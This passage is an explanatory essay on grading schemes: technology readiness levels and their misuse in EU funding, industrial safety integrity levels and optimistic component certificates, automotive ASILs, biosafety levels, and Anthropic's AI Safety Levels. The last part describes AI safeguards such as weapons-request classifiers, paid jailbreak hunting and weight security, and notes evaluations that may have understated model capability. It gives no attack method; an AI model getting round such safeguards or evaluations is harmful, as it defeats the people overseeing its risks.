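A technology can stop being ready when its environment changes. Héder's example is SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a digital message. When it appeared in the 1990s, breaking it was practically impossible even for rich governments. By 2015, the cost of an attack had fallen to around $100,000 of rented computing. SHA-1 had once been at TRL 9, but the scale has no level for a proven technology that has become obsolete. Héder therefore thinks that a TRL for information technology is meaningless without an environment and a date. Vacuum and radiation in space change much less, so NASA rarely had to worry about this.

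### Problems at seven organisations

Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and Google, and read the organizations' guidelines. They sorted the complaints into 15 problems. Seven concern complex systems, including the trouble with integration, reused parts and the weakest link. Six concern planning, and two concern whether the levels are right.

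Organisations differ in which technologies they assess. A consultant said that oil companies use an enormous spreadsheet to grade every component. Raytheon grades only the critical technologies, which takes less effort but relies on someone identifying the risky ones in advance. A Bombardier engineer said that his colleagues list TRLs but then use them more or less without enthusiasm.

Technologies often miss the required readiness level when a decision is due. BP then requires a report and the signatures of 15 people before the project may continue. The only other formal procedure Olechowski and colleagues found was at the Department of Defense, whose guidance covers waivers. At Google, new products followed each other within about a year, but the technologies for them could take two or three years. A product designer said the choice of technologies was "pretty haphazard" and based on asking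 whether something would be ready in time.

The people who know a technology best often assign its readiness level themselves. A manager at John Deere said that "the person who favors the technology will interpret the TRL higher" than colleagues do. The higher rating need not be dishonest, because terms such as "demonstrated" and "proven" leave room for judgement, particularly when a device has passed some tests and failed others. Enthusiasts tend to judge such cases generously. Alstom's divisions used at least three versions of the scale, so the same device could have had different levels within the company.

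Interviews like these show what kinds of problem occur but not how often. NASA, the most experienced user, and Google, a newcomer, reported few problems, while John Deere and Bombardier reported the most. Olechowski and colleagues see a learning curve in which complaints rise and then fall as an organisation gains experience, but a sample of seven organisations, with one to seven interviewees at each, can only suggest such a pattern.

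Similar complaints come from outside the West. China issued military TRL standards in 2012, and Cheng and colleagues later surveyed weapons institutes and contractors. Nearly 70% of respondents said some criteria did not match engineering practice, and only 40% regularly organised or attended training. The sample was small, but it included institutes that had drafted the standards, which if anything makes the criticism more striking.

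### How the scale reached EU funding

The European Space Agency adopted TRLs in the mid-2000s, and the International Organization for Standardization published a TRL standard for space systems in 2013. The scale reached other fields in Europe through industrial policy. In 2011 an expert group drawn largely from big companies advised the European Commission to apply TRLs to all its research funding. Many of these companies already used the scale as suppliers to space agencies and armed forces. The group wanted to bridge the "valley of death", where promising research fails to become a product for lack of money. From 2014 the EU's Horizon 2020 programme used TRLs in calls for proposals on subjects from nanotechnology to paper-based electronics.

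Héder argues that the scale became less concrete as it moved from NASA to the EU. NASA, the Pentagon and their contractors had handbooks describing what counts as evidence, and used assessors from outside the development team. The European Commission adopted a list of nine short phrases, with no guidance for most fields, and dropped the separate minimums for different types of part. NASA had deliberately overlapped its research programmes by a level or two so that technologies did not fall between them, whereas EU funding calls set strict boundaries.

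He also thinks that the expert group misunderstood failure. If 10% of technologies dropped out at each of the eight steps from TRL 1 to TRL 9, only 43% would reach the end, and if 20% dropped out, only 17% would. NASA expected such losses and ended 15–20% of its basic technology projects each year to make room for new ones. The expert group set no acceptable rate of failure and described the return on one stage of investment as "de-facto guaranteed".

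The grants were also small for what they were supposed to achieve. One EU scheme offered projects €1–2 million, and at most €3 million, to get from TRL 6 to TRL 9. Elsewhere in the programme, grants of about the same size covered the much cheaper steps in the middle of the scale. Héder estimated that the final steps really cost at least ten times as much.

Héder predicted that without guidance for each field, TRLs would become "a source of confusion and a subject of abuse" among people seeking EU money. His historical case is convincing, particularly on the missing handbooks. But his cost figures come mostly from aerospace, and software may not become ten times more expensive towards the end of development. He could not test his prediction because hardly any of the projects had finished when he wrote.

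EARTO had raised some of the same concerns in 2014, as the programme began. Its members run many EU projects, which gave it both experience and a stake in how the Commission awarded money. It warned that the scale assumes steady progress, whereas a product in pilot production may turn out to be impossible to manufacture as designed and have to go back to the laboratory. If the grant pays only for work at high TRLs, the funding stops just when the project needs more research. EARTO also objected that the EU's levels lacked sound definitions and covered single technologies, with little about manufacturing, markets or whether an organisation is prepared to use an innovation. It still thought that a version of the scale adapted to funding could help to decide eligibility.

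### What Horizon Europe's projects report

Under Horizon Europe, which followed Horizon 2020, a project's TRL can decide whether it may apply for a grant. The European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that supports start-ups and new inventions, has three main types of grant. Pathfinder covers TRL 1 to 4, Transition starts at TRL 3 or 4 and aims for 5 or 6, and the Accelerator covers TRL 6 to 8. A company whose product is at TRL 5 therefore has a reason to claim 6 and apply to the Accelerator. A company with a finished product has a reason to claim a lower level, since Horizon Europe's grants generally don't pay for work beyond TRL 8.

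The Commission's August 2025 study gives some indication of how reliable these claims are. Trucco and colleagues started with 15,148 projects and had TRL data for about 2,460 of them, or 16%, because projects can leave the question blank. Project teams report their starting, current and final levels. Only 525 of the projects had ended, so most of the final levels are forecasts.

At the start, 63% of projects reported being at TRL 3 or lower, and by the end only 12% were or expected to be. The reported share at TRL 6 to 8 rose from 13% to 47%. Most projects gained two levels (39%) or three (30%). About 2% gained six or more. These were mainly projects that involved little technology, such as economic models, and their teams had interpreted the scale loosely.

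Only one project reported a decline, from TRL 9 to TRL 8, and Trucco and colleagues left it out of their chart. Another 3% reported no progress. Setbacks are normal in research, so one decline among more than 2,300 projects is unlikely to reflect what happened in the laboratories. This is partly because the form compares the starting level with the expected final level, so a team that slips back and recovers has no decline to report. Few people would also tell their funder that they expect their technology to get worse.

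The study has better evidence of candour from 466 projects whose calls specified a target level. Of these, 43% reported or expected to reach the target, 40% were one level short and about 13% were further behind. Only 5% were above it. If everyone were inflating their results, more projects would presumably have claimed to reach the target. But they had little to lose by admitting a shortfall, because projects are not obliged to reach the target. The calls also often gave a range, so the size of a shortfall depends on which end of the range it is measured from.

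In a survey of the Commission's project officers, who oversee the grants, 89% of respondents saw a risk that projects deliberately overstate or understate their TRL. Only 113 of 441 officers replied, and their answers don't show how often projects actually do this. The survey and follow-up interviews also found that checking a reported TRL is not mandatory for all officers, that nobody had instructed them to do it systematically, and that they lacked tools and guidance. They thought they would probably notice a large discrepancy when they reviewed a project's results. An error of one level, which is enough to make a project eligible, would be much harder to spot.

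Trucco and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion about money than their data allow. Projects at TRL 6 to 8 account for about €1 billion at the start and €5.3 billion at the end, which they take as a sign that the funding works. But both figures come from the same set of grants, sorted first by starting level and then by final level. Without similar projects that received no grant, nobody can tell how much of the progress the funding caused. Trucco and colleagues also recommend more support for high-TRL work in the next research programme, so levels that applicants chose and few people checked are helping to shape a budget for which the Commission has proposed €175 billion.

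### One rough scale or seven finer ones

There is still a good case for keeping the scale. Trucco and colleagues describe it as a broad summary for non-specialists, and 79% of the officers in their survey considered it a suitable way to capture progress. The EU funds thousands of projects in dozens of fields, and a minister cannot read a technical report on each. Héder criticises the scale but thinks a common vocabulary could help researchers from different countries and traditions work together. Where proper guidelines exist, using the levels also requires engineers to test their work and document the results. John Deere had not formally tied TRLs to its project stages, but its staff saw the benefit of doing so, because it helps people understand that they should not invent new technology in the middle of developing a product.

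This defence is stronger when people use the level to start a discussion than when they use it to make a decision. If a researcher says "about TRL 4" and a colleague would have said 5, they can discuss the tests and no harm is done. If a grant depends on the answer, the same vagueness can determine who gets the money. Using fewer levels might be more honest. EARTO observed that many organisations find nine too many, and that the European Investment Bank uses only four stages: research, development, innovation and production.

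Other reformers want more scales. An Australian agency created an index of commercial readiness because a technology that works can still fail to find buyers or a bank willing to finance it. The index's first stage, at which the commercial case is still hypothetical, overlaps with TRLs 2 to 8. The US Department of Energy grades how close a technology is to adoption, and since 2025 Horizon Europe has been testing a scale of societal readiness in its climate, energy and mobility research.

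The most ambitious proposal comes from MultiRATE, an EU-funded group of research organisations, companies and public authorities that includes TNO in the Netherlands. *A holistic framework for assessing the uptake potential of EU-funded security research* (van der Lee, Peters and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026) keeps the TRL and adds six scales: societal acceptance, security, integration, manufacturing, commercial readiness, and one for law, privacy and ethics together. The group also plans a combined "holistic" level and a tool to forecast how much work the next level would take.

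Separate scales would prevent some of the misreadings described above. A police force considering a new camera system could see that the technology works, that nobody has connected it to the existing databases and that its use of personal data may be illegal. It would learn only that the technology works from a single TRL 8. The forecasting tool would address the complaint that a TRL doesn't show how much work remains, if the group can find enough reliable data to train it.

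The proposal is still a concept, with no results. Two of the four reviewers approved the revised version with reservations. Van der Lee and colleagues found no established scale for the general security of a product, or for law, privacy and ethics, so they have to invent these. Some of the obstacles they list are not a matter of maturity. Security research often goes unused because each country has its own laws and public authorities are the main buyers. A legal level might therefore have to differ between countries.

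More scales also mean more levels for applicants to assess, and the group would allow self-assessment as well as third-party checks. Officers who already cannot verify one number would have seven to verify. The combined level is the least promising part, because it could hide a fatal weakness just as the lander's average did. John Deere tried an earlier formula that combines the readiness of components with that of their connections, but gave up when the arithmetic "didn't work". Olechowski and colleagues doubt that any single number can usefully describe a complex system, and would rather give managers a clear picture of all the components. A camera system with excellent technology but no legal basis for its use could still get a respectable combined score, which would make the legal problem harder to notice.

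## Safety integrity levels and the sale of certified components

Unlike readiness levels, safety integrity levels (SILs) are based on probabilities, which engineers can add up to get a meaningful level for a whole chain of parts. But sellers tend to attach SILs to single parts, where they mean much less.

SILs come from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for safety systems that use electrical or programmable equipment. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) traces the standard's origins to the move from relays to software. Before the 1980s, industrial plants used simple relays to shut down in an emergency, and engineers could follow what a relay did. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that software was suitable, because a fault could stay hidden until some unusual condition triggered it. The commission published the standard in 1998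 and revised it in 2010. Manufacturers work mainly to IEC 61508, while plant owners and their contractors follow IEC 61511, a related standard for the process industry, when they build and run safety systems made from bought parts.

A SIL is an assurance grade, like Anthropic's similarly named AI Safety Levels. The hazard determines which level a safeguard needs.

### From a hazard to a SIL

Lundteigen uses the example of a tank that separates gas from liquid. About once a year, a valve on the outlet closes when it should not, and the pressure could then rise until the tank explodes. If the owner will tolerate dangerous overpressure only once in 1,000 years, the tank's protection must make it 1,000 times rarer.

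A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten reduces risk by a factor of 10. An automatic shutdown has to supply the remaining factor of 100, so it may fail at most once in 100 demands. A failure probability of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter level, SIL 2. The relief valve gets no SIL because the standard does not cover purely mechanical devices.

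| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilities on demand apply to functions that have to act less than once a year on average, such as the tank's shutdown. The hourly rates apply to functions that act more often or all the time, such as railway signalling. Even specialists confuse the two measures. In *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, the safety consultant Felix Redmill (2000) imagines equipment that fails dangerously 10⁻² times per hour when the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁹. To meet that rate, the protection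 must fail no more than once in ten million demands, a far stricter requirement than SIL 4. Redmill treats this probability of 10⁻⁷ as an hourly rate and arrives at SIL 2.

In a real plant, several faults can lead to the same accident. Engineers often account for this with layers of protection analysis. They list each initiating fault, multiply its frequency by the failure probability of every safeguard that would apply, and add up the results. In another of Lundteigen's examples, the total is one overpressure event in 833 years, while the limit is one in 10,000 years. Adding a shutdown function with a failure probability of 0.05 lowers the frequency to one in 16,667 years. That function needs only SIL 1, even though it helps prevent an explosion.

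The result is less exact than it looks, because many of the frequencies are companies' standard values, which rest partly on expert judgement. Someone also has to decide how often a fatal accident is tolerable.

### Why a high SIL is bad news

If the tank had no relief valve, the shutdown alone would have to reduce the risk by the whole factor of 1,000, and the same cautious rounding would put it at SIL 3. The required level would rise because the plant had less protection elsewhere. The levels alone therefore give no reason to think that a plant with a SIL 3 shutdown is safer than one with a SIL 1 shutdown, though a visitor might well conclude that it is.

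The 61508 Association, an industry group, explains to people who sell safety equipment in *The IEC61508 Salesperson's hymn sheet* (2017) that if a client needs a SIL 2 function, the risk of a fatal accident without it is more than 100 times what the client considers tolerable. At SIL 3 it is more than 1,000 times. The association doubts that any customer would want to admit to a risk that needs SIL 4. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4 because they think nobody could realistically build and operate such a function, although many railway signalling functions comply with it.

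### A SIL 3 sensor in a SIL 1 function

A safety function usually has a sensor, a logic solver that decides whether to act, and a "final element" such as a valve. For a single component with no backup, engineers estimate the average probability of failure on demand as

PFDavg ≈ λDU × T / 2

Here λDU is the hourly rate of dangerous undetected failures, meaning failures that would stop the component from doing its safety job and that go unnoticed until a test or a real emergency. T is the number of hours between tests. A failure is equally likely at any point between two tests, so a broken component goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The formula assumes that failures are rare, that each test finds every fault and that repairs are quick.

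Suppose a plant buys a sensor advertised as "SIL 3 capable", with a λDU of 10⁻⁷ per hour. It connects the sensor to a logic solver with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and a shutdown valve with a λDU of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour:

| Part | Tested every year (T = 8,760) | Tested every six months (T = 4,380) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Logic solver | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Valve | 0.0131 | 0.0066 |
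| Whole function | 0.0137 (SIL 1) | 0.0069 (SIL 2) |

With yearly testing, the function reaches only SIL 1. The valve accounts for 96% of the total probability of failure, so even a perfect sensor would leave the function in SIL 1. Testing every six months moves the same hardware into SIL 2 because the plant finds valve failures sooner, even though the valve fails just as often.

The valve's failure rate is realistic. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) draws on some 30,000 maintenance notices and work orders, reviewed by hand by experts, from oil and gas facilities mostly off the Norwegian coast. Shutdown valves between 3 and 18 inches across had exactly this average rate. Valves are often the weak point because they may sit still for years in contact with the fluid they are supposed to stop. In *Avoiding SIL Misconceptions*, Coleman, a marketing manager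 at Emerson, which makes final elements such as valves, attributes at least half of dangerous undetected failures to them.

The SIL 2 result is also sensitive to the valve's failure rate. With six-monthly tests, the function would still be in SIL 2 if the sensor failed ten times as often as its maker claimed, but it would drop to SIL 1 if the valve failed only 50% more often than assumed. Ottermo and colleagues found much larger differences between sites. Average failure rates for shutdown valves of all sizes ranged from 1.1 to 6.9 per million hours, although the highest figure comes from only eight failures.

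Closing the valve for more frequent tests may interrupt production, so some plants move it only part of the way while the process is running. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it can close completely.

Coleman lists two conditions that a safety function must meet besides falling within the right probability band. The hardware must have enough redundancy for the level, and the makers of every part must have taken enough care to avoid design mistakes. If the valve is only "SIL 1 capable", she caps the whole function at SIL 1, however low the calculated probability of failure is. Three "SIL 3 certified" parts may still form a function that falls short of SIL 3. The 61508 Association warns that even a SIL 2 function may need mostly "SIL 3 capable" parts.

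### Why a device has no SIL of its own

Under IEC 61508, a SIL belongs to a function, such as "close the inlet when the pressure is too high". The OPC Foundation, an industrial software group, reproduces the standard's wording that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". A "SIL 3 system" is only potentially capable of supporting functions up to SIL 3. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* gives the more modest term "claim limit", which would be less attractive as a product label.

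This is partly because a manufacturer can't always know which failures are dangerous. Angela Summers, president of the safety consultancy SIS-TECH, gives the example of a solenoid, an electrically operated device that controls the air supply to a valve. If the valve closes when the power is cut, a burnt-out coil shuts the plant down, which is inconvenient but safe. If the valve needs power to close, the same fault is dangerous. The same solenoid therefore has a different dangerous failure rate in each case.

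Redmill described this misuse and many others in 2000, when the standard was still new:

| What people do | Why it is a mistake |
|---|---|
| Quote a SIL without naming the standard | Standards derive their levels in different ways |
| Claim a SIL because the developers followed the right process | A good process gives confidence but does not prove a failure rate |
| Claim a SIL because of a low calculated failure rate | The estimate may be optimistic, and the developers may not have followed the process |
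| Call something "a SIL 3 pump" to mean that it is reliable | A SIL concerns dangerous failures, and preventing harmless ones to the same standard wastes money |
| Give a component a SIL | Its safety depends on the application |
| Reuse a system wherever the same SIL applies | A trivial-looking difference in design or use can make it unsafe |
| Assume that a SIL covers every important quality | An emergency radio link can tolerate brief dropouts but not an hour's restart |
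| Add levels together, as in "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" | The parts may not be independent |
| Forget that a safety system can cause harm | A false fire alarm can start a stampede in a nightclub |
| Rely on the SIL of software without studying how it might fail | The level does not show which failures are likeliest or most dangerous |

Redmill relied on his professional experience and did not count how often people made these mistakes. He also blamed the standards, which he thought explained SILs badly.

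He was too strict about adding levels together, at least for the current edition. As Lundteigen explains the rules, two SIL 2 channels in parallel can meet the redundancy requirement for SIL 3. The failure probability must still be low enough, and that depends partly on how independent the channels are. Suppose the plant in the worked example installed two of its valves, either of which could stop the flow, and tested them yearly. The probability that both had failed by coincidence would average about 0.0002. But Ottermo and colleagues estimate that 8% of such valve failures affect both valves at once, for instance because the same dirt clogs them. Shared causes would therefore add about 0.001, more than four times the probability of a coincidental double failure.

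### How software earns a SIL

Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate by counting failures, but this doesn't work for new software. Software does not wear out, so every fault in it is a mistake someone made in the specification, design or code. Testing cannot establish its failure rate in a reasonable time. A SIL 3 function in constant use must fail dangerously less than once in ten million hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would require about 30 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or about 3,400 years on one machine.

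Under IEC 61508, the safety integrity level (SIL) determines how carefully developers must work. The standard's tables list methods and grade how strongly each is recommended at each level. For example, automatic checking of code for error-prone constructions has no particular recommendation at SIL 1 or 2 but is "highly recommended" at SIL 3 and 4, so a developer who skips it at those levels has to justify the decision. Some manufacturers build such rules into their products. ABB's safety controller, which Lundteigen describes, lets engineers write functions up to SIL 3 as block diagrams but allows flow-chart-like sequences only up to SIL 2.

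A software SIL is therefore a record of the effort put into development. Redmill calls the choice of methods for each level a value judgement, so nobody should assume that SIL 3 software fails one-tenth as often as SIL 2 software. He also cites a warning from two other engineers, Hamilton and Rees, about developers who claim that a system is SIL 3 because they followed the SIL 3 process. The process produces evidence that somebody still has to assess, and Redmill thinks that even then the evidence usually falls short of proof.

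Machine learning fits this approach badly because developers specify the system implicitly, through its training data, and reviewers can't check its behaviour line by line as they can with conventional code. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI in safety functions. A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies suggests ways to address these problems. The standard's third edition will also clarify how its scope treats AI, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. DPS, Albania's standards body, records in its listing *IEC 61508-3 ED3* that the software part reached the formal approval stage in June 2026.

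### What a certificate is worth

IEC 61508 doesn't require product certification, and Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) notes that the standard is not harmonised under any EU directive. Much of the demand for certificates therefore seems to come from buyers, who want a quick way to compare products. Firms such as exida and the German TÜV companies issue the certificates.

Intertek, a testing company that also sells these assessments, admits in *What IEC 61508 Certificates Really Mean* (2026) that there is no single worldwide scheme for certifying products to the standard, so certifiers interpret it differently and some certificates leave out essential information. A useful certificate would specify the safety function, the failure rates, the assumed interval between tests and the limits on use.

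exida's *Assumed 10 Demands Per Year* compares two certificates for the same solenoid valve, one from a rival and one from exida. The rival's gives 4.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, while exida's gives 1.88 × 10⁻⁷, more than 400 times as high. The lower figure came with a note stating that it was based on ten demands a year. exida knows of no company in the process industry that would accept so many. exida has an interest in criticising a rival's certificate, but a buyer who compared only the two rates would have been badly misled.

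Summers reviewed a range of manufacturers' safety manuals in 2008 and concluded that the SILs claimed for many devices were higher than field data could support. She cited an industry guideline in which the makers of pressure transmitters, a common type of sensor, claimed average times between dangerous failures three to ten times longer than users experienced. The manufacturers may have been following the rules, because the standard let them predict failure rates by analysing a design, without checking the predictions in the field. These analyses typically left out corrosion, blockages and wear.

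The engineer Harvey Dearden found similar gaps in 2012. Typical certificates implied 1,000 years between dangerous failures for a pressure transmitter, while field databases gave 150. The figures were 2,900 and 150 years for temperature transmitters, and 200 and 115 for remotely operated valves. He pointed out that in real plants people stand on equipment, scaffolding hits it and water drips on it. Dearden called his figures "ranging shots", so they are better evidence that certificates are optimistic than of the size of the gap. Even the smaller gap for valves, however, would lower the worked example from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

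Summers also accused analysts of manipulating the *safe failure fraction*, the share of a device's failures that are safe or detected. The standard uses this fraction to decide whether a device needs a backup, as a check on optimistic failure rates. A simple device with no backup can support SIL 2 only if the fraction is at least 60%. One valve fell just short, at 59.2%. Its analysts then counted "no effect" failures, which don't stop the valve from working, as safe ones. These outnumbered the real failures, so the fraction rose to 80.9% and the valve qualified for SIL 2, even though it had as many dangerous failures as before.

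Summers expected little from the revision of the standard then under way, but it seems to have dealt with this trick. Lundteigen explains that under the current rules, "no effect" failures don't count towards the fraction.

In Chemical Processing's *Kiss Off Safety System Myths* (2011), Summers compares two hypothetical devices. Device A fails once in 5,000 years, always dangerously and without warning. Device B fails every five years, but its diagnostics catch 99.9% of the failures. If all of B's failures are dangerous, each device has one undetected dangerous failure in 5,000 years. Yet B can get a SIL 3 certificate, while A can get SIL 1 at most, even though B fails 1,000 times as often. Each detected failure either shuts the plant down or leaves it running without protection until someone repairs the device.

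The 61508 Association wants salespeople to rely less on certificates. It tells them that "Products don't have SILs" and that a certificate without the report behind it is "a waste of paper", because the designer of a safety function needs the reliability data and the conditions attached to it. Salespeople should first show that their company manages functional safety properly, which the standard requires. Employing a certified expert doesn't prove this.

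There is still a good case for certificates. Intertek argues that a clear certificate, backed by a sound report, gives buyers independent evidence and makes it easier to design and check a safety function. Few customers could inspect a manufacturer's software development themselves. Dearden doubts the failure rates, but suggests that certificates may be valuable mainly because they assess how well the manufacturer avoids design mistakes. Field data measure this part of a SIL worst, especially for software.

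### Prior use

Plants can also choose a device because it has worked well for them before. IEC 61511 calls this "prior use", and IEC 61508 has a similar route called "proven in use". Summers prefers this experience to certificates, and would be willing to put her Device A in a SIL 3 function if it suited the process. The second edition of IEC 61511 (2016) also requires reliability data to come from similar devices in similar conditions.

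A claim based on prior use needs an extensive operating history. Lundteigen cites exida's suggestion of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which 1,000 devices would take about 3.4 years to accumulate. A new product has no such history, and a software update can make an existing product's history irrelevant. The 61508 Association tells suppliers not to offer prior use as evidence, because only the user knows how the device performed in a particular application. Lundteigen does describe manufacturers using field experience, but they depend on their customers to record it properly.

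Users can also be too optimistic about failure rates. In one case exida rejected a user's unusually low failure rates for final elements because it did not know how the user had collected them, and preferred an offshore industry database that counts all failures. A plant's recorded failure rates will be too low if it forgets to record a stuck valve or blames the maintenance crew for it. Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a rewritten annex on proven in use among the changes in the third edition. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

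### ASIL D and the car on the road

The car industry has its own version of the scale. A 1994 British guideline that Redmill describes set the level only by how well the people in a vehicle could control it after a failure. ISO 26262, the current standard for road vehicles, adds how severe the injuries could be and how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. These three factors determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough.

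The standard grades severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means hardest to control. Its table matches the sum of the three grades, so a total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Suppose a fault could make the steering pull sharply to one side at motorway speed. The crash could kill (3), people drive on motorways often (4) and few drivers could correct the pull (3), so preventing the fault is an ASIL D goal. If nearly every driver could correct it, controllability would be 1 and the goal would be ASIL B. Removing the driver can raise the ASIL for the same fault, because nobody is left to correct it.

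Chipmakers advertise processors as "ASIL D", often before they know which cars will use the chips. They assume a set of safety requirements, develop the chip with the methods for ASIL D and document their assumptions. The label can be good evidence of careful development and of hardware that detects its own faults. The carmaker still has to check that the assumptions fit the car, and that the sensors, software and brakes around the chip are good enough.

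An ASIL also doesn't measure how well a car drives. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a processor corrupting a calculation. If a program mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow while the chip executes every instruction correctly, the chip has still performed as certified. Carmakers have to use a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the road.

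## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use when they handle dangerous germs, not on industry's similarly named safety integrity levels. Biologists grade the danger of a germ and the containment a laboratory provides on separate scales, which people often confuse. Anthropic at first used a single scale for both the danger of a model and the safeguards it requires.

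### Germs and laboratories

A *risk group* is a hazard grade for a pathogen, from 1 to 4, based on how ill it makes people, how easily it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat the disease. A *biosafety level* is an assurance grade for a laboratory, also from 1 to 4. At level 1, staff work on an open bench and wash their hands. At level 2, they restrict access and use ventilated cabinets for work that could create sprays. Level 3 adds ventilation that makes air flow into the room rather than out of it. At level 4, staff wear suits with their own air supply or use sealed cabinets.

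A pathogen's risk group often matches the biosafety level at which laboratories handle it, but it doesn't have to. American guidelines put HIV in risk group 3, yet hospital laboratories routinely test blood for it at biosafety level 2. A laboratory that grows the virus in large, concentrated amounts needs level 3 because that work is riskier.

The World Health Organization (WHO) may have added to the confusion. A table in the 2004 edition of its *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* paired each risk group with a biosafety level, although WHO told readers to assess the actual work before choosing a level. In the 2020 edition, WHO acknowledged a common misconception that a pathogen's risk group directly determines the laboratory's level, and it stopped organising its advice around risk groups or biosafety levels. Laboratories now start from core requirements and add "heightened control measures" or,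 rarely, "maximum containment measures", depending on the pathogen, the procedure and the staff's competence. The US government's guidance kept its four levels, so the old numbers are still in everyday use.

### One number for models and safeguards

Anthropic announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The policy covers catastrophic risks, in which an AI model directly causes large-scale devastation. An AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own. The same labels named the safeguards for each kind of model, so "Claude is ASL-3" could have meant that the model was dangerous or that it was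 well guarded.

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 revision that confined "ASL" to safeguards also introduced *capability thresholds*. These are specified abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic could then match safeguards to particular abilities instead of to broad categories of models.

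The same revision weakened one of the original triggers. Anthropic had treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards, partly because it wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat. A year later, it decided that this ability, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3. A model that reached that level would now prompt only further evaluation and faster preparation.

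In March 2025 Anthropic dropped another part of the original design, its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model could be close to expert level in biology but mediocre at running its own research, or the reverse. The safeguards still had numbered levels, but the abilities that triggered them no longer followed a single order.

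| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | "ASL" names both models and safeguards |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | "ASL" names only safeguards; capability thresholds are separate |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping states' weapons programmes; the threshold for automating AI research becomes two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
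| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | ASLs describe only existing safeguards; Risk Reports and a safety roadmap begin |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer definition of doubled AI progress |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to govern the company, can request external reviews and approves the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
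| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Steady or slowing AI progress cannot meet the research threshold |

Anthropic also broke some of its early rules in small ways, which it lists on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have understated what the model could do. The company judged the risk minimal. It improved how it tracked compliance in response, but it also made the rules more flexible and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

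### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include *classifiers*, AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, ways of getting around such restrictions. Other measures, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's network, protect the model's *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of it.

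Under the policy at the time, Anthropic could release a model under ASL-2 if it was far enough from every threshold, or under ASL-3 if it had passed a threshold and a further assessment had confirmed that nothing stronger was necessary. Opus 4 did not clearly fit either case. Anthropic could no longer show that the model would give little help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a weapon, but it had not shown that the model would give serious help. Anthropic therefore activated ASL-3 as a precaution.

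Anthropic (2026) later called this problem a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0. Its models could pass most of the tests of biology knowledge that staff could run quickly, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen in a real laboratory with a model's help. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such trials finish.

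Holden Karnofsky helped devise this kind of policy in 2023 and later led Anthropic's work on version 3.0. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that more than nine months after activating ASL-3, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to persuade governments to act.

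People inside the company also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. According to Karnofsky, some thought the security standard meant that even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights could not steal them, while others thought it required less. Anthropic settled the question on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard. It argued that a biological attack was more likely to come from many people using a jailbroken model than from a theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just before announcing that it had met it, which makes the achievement harder to judge.

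### How other people used the label

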